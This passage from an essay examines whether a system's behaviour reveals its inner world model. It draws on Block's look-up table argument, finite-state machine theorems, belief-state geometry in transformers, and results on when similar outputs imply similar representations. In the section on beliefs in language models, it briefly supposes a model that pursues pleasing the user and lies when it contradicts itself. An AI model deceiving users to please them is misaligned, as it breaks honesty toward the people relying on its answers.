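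A functionalist can accept all this, since the machine's inner states don't interact as a person's do. McDermott (2013) notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the textbook writers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson use the machine only against input–output functionalism, the view that the right inputs and outputs are enough for a mind. This view is behaviourism in most respects. Block's doubts about functionalism proper are separate, and concern systems in which crowds of tiny operators imitate the causal organisation of a brain.

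### Does the machine have a world model?

Block's argument is about intelligence, but it can also be applied to world models. The route driver is a small version of his machine. She would be a complete version if she had memorised which turn to take after every possible history of a trip, including every closure, flood and parade, and the answer to every possible question about the town.

By the behavioural definition, she has a world model simply because she copes with everything. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to give up that definition.

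The predictive sense gives a less obvious result. Her turns alone make up a policy, not a transition function. But she also has the right answers stored for questions such as where a left turn at the church would lead, and her answers to all such questions together fully meet Richens and colleagues' definition. She never consults these answers when she drives, and the entries that answer questions and the entries that produce turns have no effect on each other. If someone altered every answer about the bridge, she would describe the town wrongly but still drive through it correctly.

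Much the same is true in the structural sense. An analyst could draw a street plan from her entries, since they agree about which streets connect. But she only matches the history so far against her memory and reads off the next turn, so the relations between entries never affect the result. Yildirim and Paul's stricter wording requires a representation to affect behaviour, and by that standard she has no street plan.

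So two systems can behave identically even if only one of them uses a model, and similar behaviour doesn't entail that two systems use similar models. This doesn't establish how often such cases occur.

### A table too large to exist

Most people first reply that nobody could build such a machine, and Block himself calculates how large it would have to be. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block assumes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so only the judge's 50 sentences vary. Even if he keeps to sentences that make sense, that leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

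Much simpler tasks raise the same difficulty. Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) replaces conversation with addition. It responds to John Searle's Chinese room, an argument about whether someone who follows rules for handling symbols understands them. In Levesque's version, a person who can't add sits in a room with a book. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to return the total.

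Book A is a look-up table. It has a chapter for every possible first number, a section in each chapter for every possible second number, and so on to a depth of twenty, where the total appears. There are 10¹⁰ possible numbers at each of the twenty levels, so Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. If the table had only 10²⁰ entries, close to the most that anyone could store when he wrote, the chance of it containing a random list would be one in 10¹⁸⁰.

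Book B is a pamphlet with a 10 × 10 table of the sums of all pairs of single digits, and instructions for working through the twenty numbers column by column from the right, writing down the last digit of each column's total and carrying the rest. Levesque thinks that someone who memorises Book B learns to add, whether or not she realises it, while someone who memorises Book A doesn't. Book A can't exist, so anyone who gets these sums right has to take the numbers apart and combine partial results. Levesque claims that we would call any such procedure addition.

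Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a look-up table could keep up a conversation. He assumes speech at 200 words a minute, five characters to a word and, on a deliberately low estimate, one bit of information per character. At that rate, about 16.7 bits a second, each further second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. A machine that filled the universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, would run out of space after 37 seconds of conversation. In a universe ten times as wide, it would last only 0.6 seconds longer. The machine must also retrieve its replies in time, and because no signal travels faster than light, this lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius that stored a terabit in each cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds. Shieber's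 later summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits the mile-radius machine better than the universe-sized one.

Block anticipated this kind of reply. He argues that behaviourists were offering an analysis of what intelligence is, and that an analysis has to hold in every possible case, including those that physics rules out. He adds that physics might allow such a table. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, a tape of any length would fit inside a head, and creatures the size of electrons could write it. Shieber's figures count against that suggestion if space has a smallest useful unit, but they don't affect his point about analyses.

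The size of the table therefore can't justify using behaviour as a definition, but it greatly helps to justify using it as evidence. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Block's machine is a problem for Turing only if he was defining thought. If he meant that anything that passes the test in the actual world thinks, a machine that can't exist in the actual world is no objection. McDermott says he can't see what difference the possible worlds make. The difference matters considerably to an observer, who can leave pure tables out of u, the probability that a system with a dissimilar model would give matching answers, once the conversation has lasted a minute and could have gone any way.

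But u covers every other way to produce the answers without a similar model, and the argument from size doesn't rule out most of these. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Its replies wouldn't be perfect, but people also misread questions, lose interest and complain about the test. Levesque's own example allows different methods too. He describes another book with a 100 × 100 table, which handles digits in pairs, and a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers and so works in base 10¹⁰. He reasonably counts both as addition. A correct total therefore proves that someone added, but not which procedure she followed or how she represented the numbers.

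The example of the drivers shows the limits of this reply. A person or a cheap computer could store 9,900 routes, so reliable deliveries on ordinary days don't rule out a table. But suppose the town has 400 stretches of street, each of which may be open or closed on any morning. That allows 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, more than 10¹²⁰, and a driver who copes with any of them can't have memorised a route for each. She doesn't need a street plan either. If all the streets are two-way, a driver who marks every street he tries and backs out of dead ends will eventually reach any address that is still connected, even in a town he has never seen before. Counting his deliveries wouldn't reveal that he lacks a plan, but timing them would, because he arrives late.

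Some defenders of the definition tried to build the limit on size into it. Block reports that Dennett urged this on him in 1978, drawing on the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The amended definition says that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly in a way that averts an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a task multiplies the work. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on inner processing. He also finds the amended definition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some variant of his machine may qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify.

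Block also describes a machine that the amendment doesn't exclude. It calculates what your fingers would type from the position and velocity of every particle in your body, solving the same equations over and over without any search. He thinks this machine is arguably unintelligent too, though he admits that he has only sketched the argument. But a faithful simulation of the map driver's brain would reproduce the inner relations that make up his street plan and use them to produce his turns. So a system might be unintelligent by Block's standards and still share a person's world model.

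### Who wrote the table, and where it came from

Another reply is that perhaps we should credit a string-searching machine's intelligence to the people who wrote its answers, and not treat the machine as a case of mindless success. Block says the same himself, and illustrates it with a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays the first grandmaster's moves against the second and the second's replies against the first, so the intelligence in his games is the grandmasters'.

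Block denies that the same holds for every machine just because people design them all. He argues that a designer can give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, and that what the machine then does with them is its own. He calls his own machine unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because people wrote its replies. He would still call it unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the same tape and no one had thought of the replies.

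The appeal to authors only partly defends the inference from behaviour. The answers are evidence of a mind, but not of a mind in the system that gives them. When the route driver learned her 9,900 routes from the map driver, her success became good evidence that somebody had a street plan. An observer who concluded that *she* had one would have made the same mistake as Jones's admirers.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the problem is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, so Block's example actually supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. If he is right, behaviour can still serve as both evidence and a definition, provided that we look at enough of it. But it is hard to find behaviour that the machine couldn't have. One obvious limitation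 is that its talk isn't connected with anything it sees or does. Another is that a machine recorded last year can't discuss this morning's news. Block replies that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss the news either. He also argues that a robot with senses of limited resolution would still face only finitely many sequences of inputs, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. A behaviourist who wants to exclude this robot too has to appeal to how it got its responses, which is not a fact about its behaviour.

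Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, traced the same path further back in his 2008 essay "GAZP vs. GLUT". (GLUT stands for "giant look-up table", and the GAZP is a principle against the possibility of philosophical zombies, beings that behave like us without being conscious.) He argued that a table whose entries all happen to be sensible is so improbable that something must explain it, and that tracing the explanation back leads to the thinking that filled the table in. His subject was consciousness, but the argument carries over to world models. Correct answers to a huge range of questions about a town don't come about by luck, so something in their history probably captured the town's layout.

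If this reply is right, behaviour is still evidence that a model exists somewhere. For a language model, the people who wrote the training text are obvious candidates for having it. But the reply can't be used to defend the definition, because it implies that the system that behaves well may not be the one that has the model.

McDermott goes further and attributes the mind to the table itself. He sets aside tables that people fill in by acting out the conversations. He supposes instead that cognitive science succeeds and someone writes a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating results in advance and storing them. An automatic procedure could repeat this until nothing was left to calculate, which would produce Block's table. The table would differ from the original program mainly in having a shorter lifespan. McDermott argues that if we credit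 the program with mental states, we should credit the table with them too, so nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand.

The argument is persuasive because each step is small. It would be odd to say that the map driver loses his street plan because he has memorised the way to the station. But if he works out and memorises all 9,900 routes and then forgets the plan, he becomes the route driver, though he delivers as well as before. No single change can now redirect thousands of trips, as a change to the plan once could. He has lost the plan, even though there may be no definite moment at which he lost it. Optimisation guarantees only that the outputs stay the same. To infer that the mental states also stay the same, McDermott needs the premise that input–output equivalence preserves them, at least when a system reaches it in this way, and that is very close to what Block denies.

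### A two-variable system and its table

A table of conversations is too large to examine. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe one that fits on a page. They begin with a recurrent system, one whose present state feeds into its next state. It has two inner variables, x and y, each either 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u, also 0 or 1, and puts out the value of x. Then it updates:

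x′ = y and y′ = x ⊕ u,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. Putting the two rules together, each output equals the output two steps earlier, flipped if the input at that earlier step was 1. If the system starts with both variables at 0 and receives a single 1 followed by zeros, it puts out 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

A look-up table could instead store the right output for every sequence of inputs up to a fixed length. It would need 2,047 entries for sequences of up to ten inputs and about two million for up to twenty, while the recurrent system needs two bits of memory however long it runs. Within the table's range, nobody could tell the two apart just by supplying inputs and reading outputs.

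Somebody who intervenes inside the two systems could tell them apart. Suppose the inputs stay at 0, so that both systems output only zeros, and somebody sets the recurrent system's y to 1 at the third step. That system then outputs a 1 at the fourth step and at every second step after it. The table has no y to set. Any number of its stored outputs can be changed, but each change affects only that entry, and no law connects it with later ones. Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who claims to find x and y among the table's addresses is imposing an interpretation, unless the table's own workings support the claim.

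Kanai and Ma also consider an intermediate case, a circuit with separate parts for x and y at each step, through which the signal passes only once. It also gives the same outputs as the recurrent system, up to a fixed number of steps. An experimenter can hold y at 1 in the recurrent system by clamping one component, but in the unrolled circuit she has to clamp a different component for each step. Kanai and Ma, who are writing about consciousness, take this to mean that the two systems are organized differently, but they leave open whether the difference matters for consciousness. It seems to matter less for a world model, because the unrolled circuit still calculates x and y at every step and uses them to get the next values. It therefore preserves the relations that the table leaves out.

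To differ from behaviourism, functionalism has to describe causal roles inside a system, not only at the boundary between the system and its surroundings. In an earlier theory, Kanai and Ma identified inner states by their complete future outputs. By that criterion, an ideal table and the recurrent system have the same functional structure. Kanai and Ma now think this criterion left out too much, and they add the effects of intervening on the inner parts.

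### Beliefs in language models

Philosophers who ask whether language models have beliefs divide in much the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein contrast interpretationists, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, with representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. For a representationalist, believing that the bridge is closed requires an inner state that represents the bridge as closed and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Block's machine, at its best, would satisfy an interpretationist who looked only at its replies, but it would not meet the representationalist's requirement.

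The look-up table objection to language models is that they may have merely memorised a vast number of answers, with a few shortcuts for new questions. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that whether this matters depends on the theory of representation. A memorised answer is enough if representing the world only means carrying information about it, but memorisation may rule out representation if that requires a robust model or reasoning that resembles ours.

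They also argue that the suspicion is false, at least as a general account. One of their cases is a language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A game can open with any of four moves, and the researchers left every game with one of those openings out of the training data. The model played just as well in the excluded games. Another case is a small network that learned a kind of clock arithmetic. It first memorised its training examples, scoring perfectly on them and badly on new ones. Only after thousands of rounds of training did it find a general method and discard what it had memorised. The network did equally well on the training examples at both stages but worked differently, and its results on new examples revealed the difference.

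For interpretationists, the harder question is whether a language model behaves steadily enough to have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein think that agents that write software support the idea that it does, since they break a goal into parts, test their work and revise their plans. But users set those goals, many such agents start each session with no memory of the last, and a slight change in the wording of a request can change what a model does. One possible defence is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and that when it contradicts itself it is lying, not lacking beliefs. The second defence is difficult to test on outputs alone, because a defender could call any inconsistency a lie.

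Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are less hesitant, and infer directly from language models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions that the models have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust inner representations, but that the evidence doesn't yet settle whether they have beliefs and desires. They expect representationalists to find the question easier than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect and alter every inner state of a language model, while the behavioural evidence is thinner than it is for people. We have a lifetime of people's behaviour to go on but only limited access to their brains, so the best evidence for comparing them with language models is behavioural on one side and internal on the other.

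## How much of a system's inner structure its complete behaviour determines

Observers see only a sample of what a system does. A complete record of its behaviour would give its output after every possible sequence of inputs. If that record did not determine some fact about the system's inner structure, no further test of its outputs could. Mathematicians have worked out what the complete record determines for two kinds of system, finite machines and the last stage of a neural network.

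### The smallest machine behind a behaviour

A finite-state machine, the kind of abstract machine Putnam used, has a finite list of states. In the version used here, each state has an output. For a driver, the states are again junctions with directions, the inputs are turns, and the output is the street corner he would report if asked.

If two different routes leave a driver at the same corner facing the same way, the same further turns will take him to the same place after either route. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode built a theorem on this idea. Two histories u and v count as the same state if, for every continuation w, the output after u followed by w equals the output after v followed by w. A finite machine can produce a behaviour only if the histories fall into finitely many such classes, and the number of classes is the number of states in the smallest machine that produces it.

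A machine that is in the same state after two histories will behave the same way from then on, given the same later inputs, so it needs different states for any two histories that some continuation separates. It therefore needs at least as many states as there are classes. A machine with exactly one state per class exists, because the class of a history and the next input together determine the class of the longer history. Any other machine of that size must also have one state per class and the same transitions between them, so the smallest machine is unique except for the names of its states. This holds for deterministic machines, in which the state and input determine the next state. If several next states are possible, there may be several different smallest machines. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, extended the construction to machines with no fixed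 starting state and built the smallest machine from responses alone.

Suppose a driver can report, after any sequence of turns, which corner he has reached. The smallest machine with that behaviour has one state for each position that his later reports could distinguish, and its transitions correspond to the connections between streets. This machine is in effect a street plan, and his complete behaviour determines it, so an observer who knew all of that behaviour could infer the plan.

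A system might not contain the smallest machine that produces its behaviour. For example, suppose a lamp glows whenever somebody has pressed a button an odd number of times. A machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can control the lamp. So can a machine that counts presses modulo four (0, 1, 2, 3, then back to 0) and lights the lamp at 1 and 3.

| Presses so far | Two-state machine | Four-state machine | Lamp |
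|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0 | off |
| 1 | odd | 1 | on |
| 2 | even | 2 | off |
| 3 | odd | 3 | on |
| 4 | even | 0 | off |

Unlike the two-state machine, the four-state machine distinguishes two presses from four, but no sequence of presses will reveal this difference. An experimenter would have to read the counter itself, because tampering with it while watching only the lamp doesn't help. If she moved the counter from 1 to 3, the lamp would stay on and respond to every later press as it would have without the change.

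If we merge 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, the larger machine turns into the smaller one. Merging the states in each class turns any deterministic machine into the smallest machine with the same behaviour. This mapping preserves the transitions, so it is the kind of structure-preserving mapping that Yildirim and Paul require of a world model. Two systems with the same complete behaviour therefore share a structure, since both map onto the same smallest machine. However, they may not map onto each other. Calude and colleagues draw two ten-state machines with a single input symbol that reproduce each other's outputs perfectly, although no mapping in either direction preserves both transitions and outputs.

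Sharing a structure in this way doesn't require much. Kanai and Ma's two-variable system is as small as it can be, because each of the four settings of x and y leads to different later outputs. The look-up table for the same behaviour has a separate entry for every history. These entries fall into four groups of equivalent histories, one for each setting, but the table makes no use of the grouping. The smallest machine therefore shows which distinctions a system with that behaviour must make in some way. It doesn't show how many more the system makes, or whether anything inside the system treats equivalent histories alike.

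How much behaviour reveals about inner structure also depends on which outputs the observer records. If we add a second lamp that glows only at 0, the four-state machine no longer behaves like the two-state one. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) describes an observer who carries only a Geiger counter. The counter reads three counts per second both one metre from a cobalt source and two metres from a caesium source with four times the activity. The observer can't tell the two situations apart without another instrument, such as one that measures distance. Similarly, a record of every typed answer that a person and a language model could give would be a complete record only of their typed behaviour.

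### How long an experiment has to be

In 1956, Edward F. Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about an unknown machine by supplying inputs and reading outputs. How much she can learn depends on whether she knows the maximum number of states the machine can have. If two machines have n states each and their behaviour differs at all, some sequence of inputs reveals the difference within 2n − 1 readings of the output.

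We can see why by sorting the states of both machines into groups by their present output, then splitting any group whose members would give different outputs one input later, then two inputs later, and so on. If a round splits no group, no later round will. The first sorting gives at least two groups, since otherwise the outputs could never differ, and 2n states can form at most 2n groups. So there are at most 2n − 2 rounds of splitting, one for each further input. When the machines differ in size, the limit is the total number of states minus two. For the two lamp machines the limit is four presses, so if the lamps agree on every reading up to then, they will always agree.

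This limit is useful only for very simple systems, such as lamps. Telling apart two ten-state machines with two buttons may take a sequence of 18 presses, and an experimenter who doesn't know which sequence to use has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 to try. A machine with only twenty on–off parts can have about a million states. Telling two such machines apart may take about two million presses, and the number of possible sequences of that length has more than 600,000 digits.

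She would also have to restart the machine before each sequence. Moore distinguished experiments on a single copy from experiments on several copies that start in the same state. With one copy, every input changes the state she is trying to identify, and Calude and colleagues report that she may be unable to work out which state it started in even if she knows all its transitions. Physicists have used this limit as a simple model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The limit also affects comparisons of people with language models, because an experimenter can restart a language model as often as she likes but can't return a person to the moment before the first question.

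No finite experiment can identify a machine if there is no limit on its size. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, students receive an unknown machine with two buttons and a light. After an hour of pressing, they have found only that one button turns the light off and the other turns it on. A two-state machine would do this, but so would a machine that behaves the same way for a million presses and then goes dark, or one that changes its behaviour after a particular sequence of a hundred presses that nobody tried.

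Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments, some machine with different behaviour would have given the same results. Fields explains that the transitions an experimenter has recorded may be the whole rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one. Experiments can therefore show that a system has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. Observation can't assure scientists that their model is complete, but Fields adds that they may still adopt the small machine as a hypothesis and design tests around it.

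Outputs can therefore prove that two systems both make certain distinctions, such as the one between an odd and an even number of presses. Researchers have since used the Myhill–Nerode idea to test whether language models' implicit maps make the right distinctions. But outputs can't prove that two systems of unknown size will keep agreeing. That conclusion requires an assumption about which machines are likely to exist. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, this assumption is part of the prior and of u, the chance that systems with different models would match.

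### Predictive states in trained networks

Text and weather aren't deterministic, so a theory of predicting them has to use probabilities. In the probabilistic version of the Myhill–Nerode idea, two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give every possible future the same probability. Causal states distinguish between pasts as little as possible without losing any information useful for prediction.

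*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that emits 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through and sees 0, 1 knows that the coin toss comes next, because a 0 from the coin would have been followed by another 0. An observer who sees 1, 0 can't tell whether the 0 was the coin toss, in which case the fixed 0 comes next, or the fixed 0, in which case a 1 comes next. Both observers should give 0 and 1 equal chances for the next symbol. But the first can be certain that the symbol after that will be 0, while the second should give 0 a probability of one quarter. A forecast of the next symbol alone doesn't capture this difference.

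An ideal observer instead keeps a belief state, a list η of probabilities for the hidden states of the source. When a symbol x arrives, she updates the list by Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source emits x while it moves from one hidden state to another. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

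Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, only to predict the next symbol. One source of symbols had three hidden states, and the ideal beliefs about which state it is in form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear read-out of the 64 numbers in the network's final layer reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted it on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing of inputs and beliefs, the pattern collapsed to the centre.

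A harder source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's patterns of activity, while distances between next-symbol forecasts accounted for only 31%. The researchers found these distinctions when they combined the activity of all the layers, but not in any single layer, including the final one.

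Trained transformers did carry the states that the theory predicts, but it is less clear that good behaviour requires a network to carry them. A theorem covers recurrent networks, whose present state is their only record of the past and so must contain everything relevant to the future. A transformer can look back over the whole text at each step, and Shai and colleagues say that the implication is much less obvious for such networks. Good behaviour doesn't require a particular format for the states either. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the harder source perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states linearly. A trained network can therefore give the same predictions as this one with a different internal arrangement.

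Shai and colleagues also note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same data. A network that learns only from the data can therefore recover at most the smallest description of the source, not the mechanism that produced it. They found belief states in the network but did not test whether it arrives at them by Bayesian updating. Their sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols.

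*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary English, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one of his own. While a small Google model wrote text, he nudged its inner activity in one of eight unrelated directions, which he had assigned places on a ring. At each word or word fragment, there was a 5% chance that the direction would switch to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a new transformer on the resulting 400,000 documents without giving it any information about the directions.

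A linear read-out from the new network identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the writing model and the ring, and 12.5% for guessing. The read-out explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs. But most of this didn't depend on the ring, since a control network trained on text that switched at random among the same eight directions reached 41% on the same documents. The average inner pattern for each direction gave better evidence of shared structure. Jerpelea fitted a circle to these patterns in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best for the network trained on the ring, but ranked in the middle for the control networks.

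The evidence is weaker for models trained on ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a larger Google model, and found 13 groups of features whose activity had roughly the right shape. If a group encodes a real mixture of beliefs, the mixture should predict the next word better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. One of the five seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person, and it also responded best when Levinson pushed the model from one state towards another. Most of the other groups tested this way showed no clearer effect than the random ones. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

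### Identical and nearly identical probabilities

Behaviour can determine more than a list of distinctions when a system reports exact probabilities for all its possible answers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, examine what those probabilities reveal about the last stage of a neural network, which is much the same in language models and image classifiers. The network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, its embedding f(x). Each possible output y, such as a word or a label, has a list of its own, the unembedding g(y). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score called a logit, f(x)·g(y), and the probability of the output is

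p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. We can picture both lists as arrows. An output is probable if its arrow is long and points in nearly the same direction as the input's.

The theorem requires a *diversity condition*, which in effect means that the model uses all M of its dimensions. More exactly, when the embedding of a reference input is subtracted from the embeddings of the other inputs, M of the differences must be linearly independent. The same must hold for the unembeddings, using a reference output. The model therefore needs at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, chooses among about 50,000 words and word fragments and has at most a few thousand dimensions, so it can easily meet the condition.

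Suppose that two models with the same M give the same probability to every output for every input, and that at least one satisfies the diversity condition. Then there is an invertible matrix A such that f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x, where f and f′ are the two models' embeddings. The proof takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an output y and that of the reference output y₀. The sum in the formula cancels, leaving f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), which has the same value in both models because their probabilities are equal. M suitable outputs give M linear equations, which are enough to express one embedding in terms of the other.

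An invertible linear map can rotate, stretch or skew a set of points, but it can't bend the set or merge two points. When such a map relates two models' embeddings, and a linear probe can recover a street plan from one model's embeddings, another linear probe can recover it from the other's. Two models that behave identically in this strict sense therefore share any world model that a linear probe can read from their embeddings.

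The result is less surprising in light of the proof. Anyone who knows the unembeddings can calculate f(x) from the output probabilities, so the final embedding contains no information beyond what those probabilities reveal. It therefore can't encode a distinction that never affects the output, like the one between two presses and four. It may also lack distinctions that the network does use. In Shai and colleagues' experiment with the harder source, the final layer was one of the places where they could not find the belief states.

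The guarantee no longer holds if the probabilities are only nearly equal. Suppose an image classifier has a two-dimensional embedding space, where each label is an arrow pointing in a different direction around a circle, and each photo's embedding lies closest to the arrow for its correct label. A second classifier has the labels shuffled among the directions, and the photos moved along with their labels. "Truck" may now be next to "horse" instead of "ship". While the arrows are short, this change shows in the outputs, because each classifier gives neighbouring labels a fair share of the probability for a truck photo.

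If we then lengthen every label's arrow by the same factor, the gaps between logits grow, and both classifiers become almost certain of the correct label. Suppose, for example, that there is one rival label and the logit gap is half the arrow's length. At length 2 the gap is 1, and the correct label gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. At length 20 the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. The two classifiers now agree almost perfectly, but the photos' embeddings haven't moved, so their two arrangements differ as much as before. For suitable shuffles, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

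Nielsen and colleagues prove that such pairs exist however close we require the outputs to be, if we measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. When they lengthened the arrows from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the two sets of embeddings stayed at about 0.001, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

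The only remaining difference between the two models is how they rank the answers they almost never give. At length 20 in the two-label example, the rival has a probability of about 0.000045. An observer who could only collect answers would see it about once in 22,000 attempts, and she would need many such errors from each system to compare two of them. She can avoid this problem with a language model if she can read its probabilities directly, but she can't do that with a person.

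Nielsen and colleagues therefore define the log-likelihood variance distance, which is more sensitive to differences in unlikely outputs. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so a fall from 0.001 to 0.00001 counts as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0.001. It rescales these logarithms and measures how much the difference between the models varies across inputs and across outputs. Under somewhat stricter diversity conditions, if the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale from 0 (a match) to 1 (no match). In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 however long the arrows became, so the shuffled model never counted as close.

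The guarantee is informative only when 2Mε is below 1, which requires a distance below 0.25 with two dimensions and below 0.0005 with a thousand. Nielsen and colleagues say that the bound is loose, and in their experiments dissimilarity grew more slowly than the bound allows. Still, a distance that small has to be measured on the probabilities of almost every possible output, including those that no user will ever see.

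Ordinary training can also produce different arrangements. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same kind of network, with two-dimensional embeddings, twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other between the automobiles and the horses. The networks did about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. Their behaviour was not nearly identical, however. The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, more than in the simulated pair with the shortest arrows. Two dimensions also force the ten classes into a ring, where each can have only two neighbours. A network with more dimensions might place the trucks near the automobiles, ships and horses at once.

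Larger networks did turn out more alike in another experiment. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 units to sort points on a plane into classes, using twenty different sets of random starting weights at each width. Among the networks that classified at least 90% of the points correctly, the wider ones were closer to each other on the new distance and had more similar representations. Success alone doesn't explain this difference, since all of these networks succeeded. They suggest that larger networks may have a built-in tendency towards similar solutions. If so, inferring similar representations from similar scores relies on a fact about how networks learn, and we would need separate evidence that this fact extends to brains.

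Even for networks that behave identically, the theorem covers only the embeddings and unembeddings. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending it to earlier layers as an open problem. Suppose one network drives like the map driver and another like the route driver, and both give exactly the same probabilities for left, right and straight on at every junction of every trip. With three possible outputs, the diversity condition allows final embeddings of at most two dimensions. The theorem guarantees that the two networks' embeddings match up to a linear map, but these embeddings only encode the probabilities of the three directions. One network may still have searched a street plan in its earlier layers while the other recalled a route.

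## When success at many goals requires a model of the environment

Equivalence theorems compare two systems' outputs but don't measure whether either system does well. An agent succeeds only if its actions suit its environment. If two drivers both do well in the same town, the town constrains how they both drive, and it may constrain them enough to give them similar models of it.

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), the paper has more than 1,700 citations, but readers still debate whether it proves what its title claims.

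Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to the exact state of a system, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. If it sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could do better by always producing whichever of the two is already more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state, and any randomness left in its responses does not make the outcome more predictable. Without that randomness, the response is a function of the state, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a "model".

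John Wentworth objects to this definition in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) because a regulator that just outputs the state it receives would count as a model of the system, however complex the system was. Richens and colleagues point out that a regulator that gave the same response in every state would also count. Virgo and colleagues add that the theorem covers only the simplest good regulators, not "every" one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sets the theorem aside because its premises rarely hold in practice.

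Wentworth also considers regulators that have only clues about the state. For these, the theorem shows only that the best simple regulator is weakly equivalent to one that works out the state and acts on it, so the regulator itself may not work out the state.

His repaired theorem adds conditions under which a system must model its environment. For example, a driver might hear the traffic news at breakfast and receive her delivery list at nine. At breakfast she can't know which streets will matter. If, for every pair of different beliefs about the roads, some possible list would call for different driving, she has to remember enough to tell those beliefs apart. If she also remembers as little as she can, her memory corresponds exactly to the belief that Bayes' rule would give her. This conclusion is about her internal state, but it depends on her driving perfectly and remembering no more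 than she needs. It also covers only her beliefs about the roads that morning, not her beliefs about what each turn would lead to.

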